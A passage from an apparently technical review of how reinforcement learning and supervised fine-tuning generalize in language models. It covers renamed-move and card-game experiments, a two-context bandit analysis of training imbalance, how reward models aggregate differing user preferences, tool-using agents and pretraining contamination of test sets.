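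Lin and colleagues then tried two changes to the training data. The first gave the moves random names in each example and stated their meanings in the prompt. In the card game, the first change varied the values of the face cards. The second added written reasoning before each answer. The table shows the share of problems that the Qwen model solved.

| Training | Sokoban, original names | Sokoban, numbered moves | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, face cards worth 11 to 13 |
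|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 0.98 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| SFT with varied prompts | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| SFT with reasoning | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.86 |
| SFT with both | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| RL | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Varied prompts almost completely solved the problem of renamed moves. Lin and colleagues conclude that varied prompts also resolve the failures Chu and colleagues reported, but the last column doesn't support this. That column uses the same card rule as the 2025 test, and varied prompts raised its score only from 0.06 to 0.07. When face cards were worth 5 or 7, varied prompts raised scores from about 0.24 to 0.70. Values of 11 to 13 require arithmetic with numbers that never occurred in training, and the model needed written reasoning for this.

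The comparison with RL also has weaknesses. The examples of reasoning came from another model already trained with RL on the same tasks, so the best SFT results depend on earlier RL. The researchers chose each method's best checkpoint by its average score on these tests, so the test contexts served as validation contexts. After RL, a Llama model solved only 43% of Sokoban puzzles even with the original names, so its low test scores on Sokoban mostly reflect poor learning rather than poor generalization.

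### When one answer is right too often

A rule that never varies is an extreme case of unbalanced training. *Connect the Dots* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) analysed milder cases in a contextual bandit with two contexts and two actions. Action 1 earns 0.6 in context 1 and 0.4 in context 2, while action 2 earns 0.4 in context 1 and 0.6 in context 2. The agent sees the context as a pair of numbers, $(0.6, 0.4)$ or $(0.4, 0.6)$. Context 1 occurs with probability $\rho$ in training.

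The best policy earns 0.6 in both contexts. If $\rho = 0.8$, a policy that ignores the context and always takes action 1 earns $0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.56$ in training, only 0.04 less than the best policy. If every test episode has context 2, the same policy earns 0.4.

The policy in this analysis chooses action 1 with probability

$$\pi(1 \mid z) = \sigma(w_1 z_1 - w_2 z_2 + b_1 - b_2).$$

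The weights $w$ let the policy respond to the context, while the biases $b$ shift its preference equally in both contexts. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the log-odds of the better action in each context. If all four parameters start at zero, the policy gradient initially changes these log-odds at the rates

$$\dot{m}_1 = 0.05\,[2.52\rho - 2.48(1-\rho)], \qquad \dot{m}_2 = 0.05\,[2.52(1-\rho) - 2.48\rho].$$

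The first term in each bracket is the effect of data from the same context, and the second is the opposing effect of data from the other context. The two effects are almost equally strong because the policy represents the contexts so similarly.

| Share of context 1 in training | Initial change in context 1 | Initial change in context 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 0.076 | −0.074 |

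When training episodes are balanced between the two contexts, the policy slowly improves in both. When 80% of episodes are in context 1, the policy improves much faster in that context but gets worse in context 2.

This can be temporary. As the policy becomes nearly certain of its action in context 1, the gradient from those episodes shrinks, and the rarer episodes have more influence on the updates. Chen and colleagues prove that the policy eventually learns both contexts if its weights can grow without limit. But in a simulation with $\rho = 0.8$, the policy still favoured action 1 in both contexts after 800,000 updates.

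They then added a small penalty on large parameters to represent a model's limited capacity. Policies trained with $\rho$ at or below 0.3, or at or above 0.7, now strongly favored one action in both contexts. Policies trained at 0.4 or 0.6 were still nearly insensitive to the mix of contexts in testing, and the balanced policy did equally well on every mix.

Unlike in CoinRun or the card game, the agent here has the information it needs. It sees the context, both contexts occur in training, and using the context earns more reward, so the failure comes from how the policy learns. The remedy is to balance how often each answer is right, which giving every prompt equal weight doesn't ensure. For example, a developer could use a thousand different yes-or-no questions equally often and still teach the model to say yes, if yes is the right answer to 900 of them. However, the analysis covers a policy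 with four parameters, so we can't infer from it how much imbalance a large language model can tolerate.

### From mathematics to other subjects

In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested transfer across a much larger change of context. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems and tested it on 12 sets of tasks in other areas, such as science and planning. RL raised the average score on these tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct answer per problem also improved mathematics scores, but did worse than RL on the other tasks.

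RL had used more data than SFT because it generated eight answers to each problem, so Hou and colleagues increased the SFT data from about 15,000 answers to about 138,000 to match. SFT then did about as well as RL on the other tasks. About 98,000 of the added answers were wrong, and including them helped, possibly because they contained correct intermediate steps. SFT on a mixture with 90% of its answers from the RL-trained model and 10% from a larger model did better than RL.

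The extra data added more answers per problem without adding new kinds of problem, so the number of contexts explains little of the improvement. The researchers suggest that larger datasets include more of the rare solution methods. Another language model labelled the methods in the answers and identified 138, and the larger datasets contained more of them. Explore-Go improved generalization in a similar way, by exposing an agent to more states in the same training levels.

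As in Lin and colleagues' study, the best SFT data came mostly from a model trained with RL. Averages over such different tasks can also hide problems with answer formats. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, the starting model scored 9.2, the RL model scored 45.7, and a model trained with SFT on the larger model's answers scored 1.1. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so guessing would score about 10. A score of 1.1 suggests the model gave its answers in a form the checker couldn't read.

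*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that the studies behind the slogan differed widely in training conditions, and many measured whether a model kept old abilities rather than whether it gained new ones. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also concludes that poor SFT generalization may result from unfavourable training conditions. This seems right, but RL still has a practical advantage because it generates varied answers itself, while SFT needs someone to collect them first.

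### Users whom the prompt doesn't identify

In RLHF, developers usually fit one reward model to comparisons from many people. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects these comparisons but isn't an input to the reward model. This meaning is broader than that of a hidden context in a contextual MDP, since it includes momentary errors of judgement. A user's lasting preferences fit both meanings, because they stay fixed during a conversation.

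They proved that, with unlimited data, a standard reward model ranks a set of possible answers $\mathcal{A}$ by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a, b).$$

$p(a,b)$ is the probability that a randomly chosen user prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$. The reward model therefore averages users' votes without weighting them by how strongly each user prefers one answer.

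Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and could mention the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 from reading about it, while the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning the grant is worth $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$ on average, but it loses 80% of the comparisons, so the reward model gives it the lower score. If low-income students gained only 2, the average would be −0.4 and the comparisons would be the same. No method can distinguish these two cases from comparisons alone, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this.

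In the three-drug example, type 1 patients rank the drugs L, S, R, and type 2 patients rank them R, S, L. Each drug then wins half of its comparisons with each of the others. A reward model trained on these comparisons would score all three equally, even though S has the highest average reward.

To measure the effect of hidden context, the researchers used a public dataset in which some people had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They trained reward models on each group's choices and on both together, then checked how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get harmful answers.

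| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with people on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, criterion hidden | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The paper's method predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. If developers judge each answer by the low end of its range, disagreement about an answer lowers its score. One version of this reduced the 25.1% to 13.4%, with 66.2% agreement on helpfulness. These are tests of reward models, so they don't show how often a chatbot trained with those models would give harmful answers.

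Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, took up the question of what a single policy for all users should maximize. They argue for the average reward and show that DPO, like a standard reward model, follows the Borda count instead. In one of their examples, three equally common types of user compare summaries:

| Summary | Type A | Type B | Type C | Average reward |
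|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward but the highest Borda count, though it wins only about 50.3% of its comparisons with either of the others. More seriously, the ranking can depend on which answers the developers happened to include. In another example, raising one answer's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two.

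*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the same tendency as choosing a compromise that no group strongly opposes. Such a compromise may be better than going by the average reward for a politically divisive question, but worse for the Pell Grant, where a minority has much more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

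Developers can't calculate the average reward from anonymous comparisons, but Shirali and colleagues show that developers can improve on DPO if they know which pairs of comparisons came from the same user. Wang and colleagues' remedy for offline reinforcement learning similarly required knowing which episodes shared a context.

### Agents that use tools over many turns

A language model agent can run programs, read files and ask questions before it finishes a task. If a user asks it to fix a software bug and tests determine the reward, the context has several parts.

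| Part | What the agent sees | Whether the agent can change it | Place in a contextual MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The instruction | No | Observed context |
| Files | Only what it opens | Yes | Original files in the context, current files in the state |
| User | Messages and replies | It can affect mood, but not lasting preferences | Preferences in the hidden context, mood in the state |
| Grader | Often nothing until the end | Only if it has access to the tests | Hidden context if fixed, otherwise part of the state |

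Papers on language model agents tend to use related models without calling them contextual MDPs. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) and *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) define a set of instructions and let the reward depend on both the instruction and the state. The instruction is in effect a context that changes only the reward. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a POMDP and gives the example of a text adventure, where the agent reads a description of its location but can't see the rest of the world.

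The first two papers assume that each action has a fixed result. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) argues that this assumption fails when users reply and tools return outputs, because the replies and outputs are not fully predictable. A contextual MDP can include this randomness in its transition probabilities.

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) distinguishes new tasks in a familiar environment from entirely new environments, which may have different states, actions and dynamics. New tasks are ordinary test contexts, but new environments fit the contextual MDP model less well because its members share their states and actions. *AgentRL* (2025) avoids this restriction by giving each task its own MDP. We could also treat all text as one shared set of actions, but the same action might then do different things in different environments, as in Procgen.

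The main experiments in *Connect the Dots* test whether agents can learn a hidden context and use it later. In one game, an agent crosses a frozen lake with holes in it by choosing among four actions. Each environment randomly assigns the actions to up, down, left and right in one of 24 possible ways, and the agent isn't told which. It completes four tasks in the same environment and writes itself a note after each one. If we treat the four tasks as one episode, the assignment is a hidden context and the note is the agent's memory.

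Chen and colleagues used RL to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on such sequences, rewarding each note for success on later tasks. Success on the first task rose from 18% to 45%, and success on the fourth rose from 28% to 76%. No agent could succeed every time on the first task. An agent that starts next to three holes, for example, fails on its first move 75% of the time.

The trained agent also did better in two other simulated environments, one of which involved computer terminals. But it did no better on later terminal tasks than on earlier ones, so it wasn't benefiting from what it had learned about that environment. The researchers suggest this was because the tasks in each terminal sequence had too little in common.

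### Whether a test prompt is new

As with Korniak and colleagues' robot policies, contexts held out from fine-tuning may already have occurred in pretraining. In Chu and colleagues' text navigation test, the held-out rule used relative directions, which were absent from the fine-tuning data, but the starting model already chose 80.8% of steps correctly under it. SFT therefore mainly removed an existing ability when it lowered accuracy to 1.3%, and RL improved that ability when it raised accuracy to 91.8%. Counting the jack, queen and king as 11, 12 and 13 is also a common convention that probably appeared in the pretraining data.

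Pretraining can make the measured generalization gap misleadingly small. Suppose 30% of the problems in a test appeared in the pretraining data, and a model solves 90% of those and 50% of the rest. Its test score is 62%, but it would solve only 50% of newly written problems of the same difficulty. If it scores 65% on its fine-tuning problems, the measured gap is 3 percentage points instead of 15. A larger test would make the 62% estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

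Comparing scores before and after fine-tuning isolates its effect but doesn't show whether the model learned something new. Xie and colleagues mention a 2025 finding by Shao and colleagues that even random rewards improved how well Qwen models generalized. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the improvement probably came from abilities the models already had.

Researchers can check whether a model has memorized answers by changing the problems slightly. *Logic-RL* (2025) alters one character's statement in a logic puzzle or reorders the statements. A model that solves the original but fails the altered version has probably memorized the original. If it solves both, it may still have seen many puzzles of the same kind in pretraining.

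Whether a context is new therefore depends on the stage of training. Developers can check their own data to see whether a prompt was new to fine-tuning, but few outsiders can check whether it was new to pretraining. Generating contexts at random after pretraining largely avoids this problem. Chen and colleagues did this with the frozen lake and with a crafting game in which made-up elements combine according to random recipes. The model can't recall a new game's recipes, so it has to discover them. It still learned what a recipe is from pretraining, so these games test whether it can identify a new context from a familiar family.
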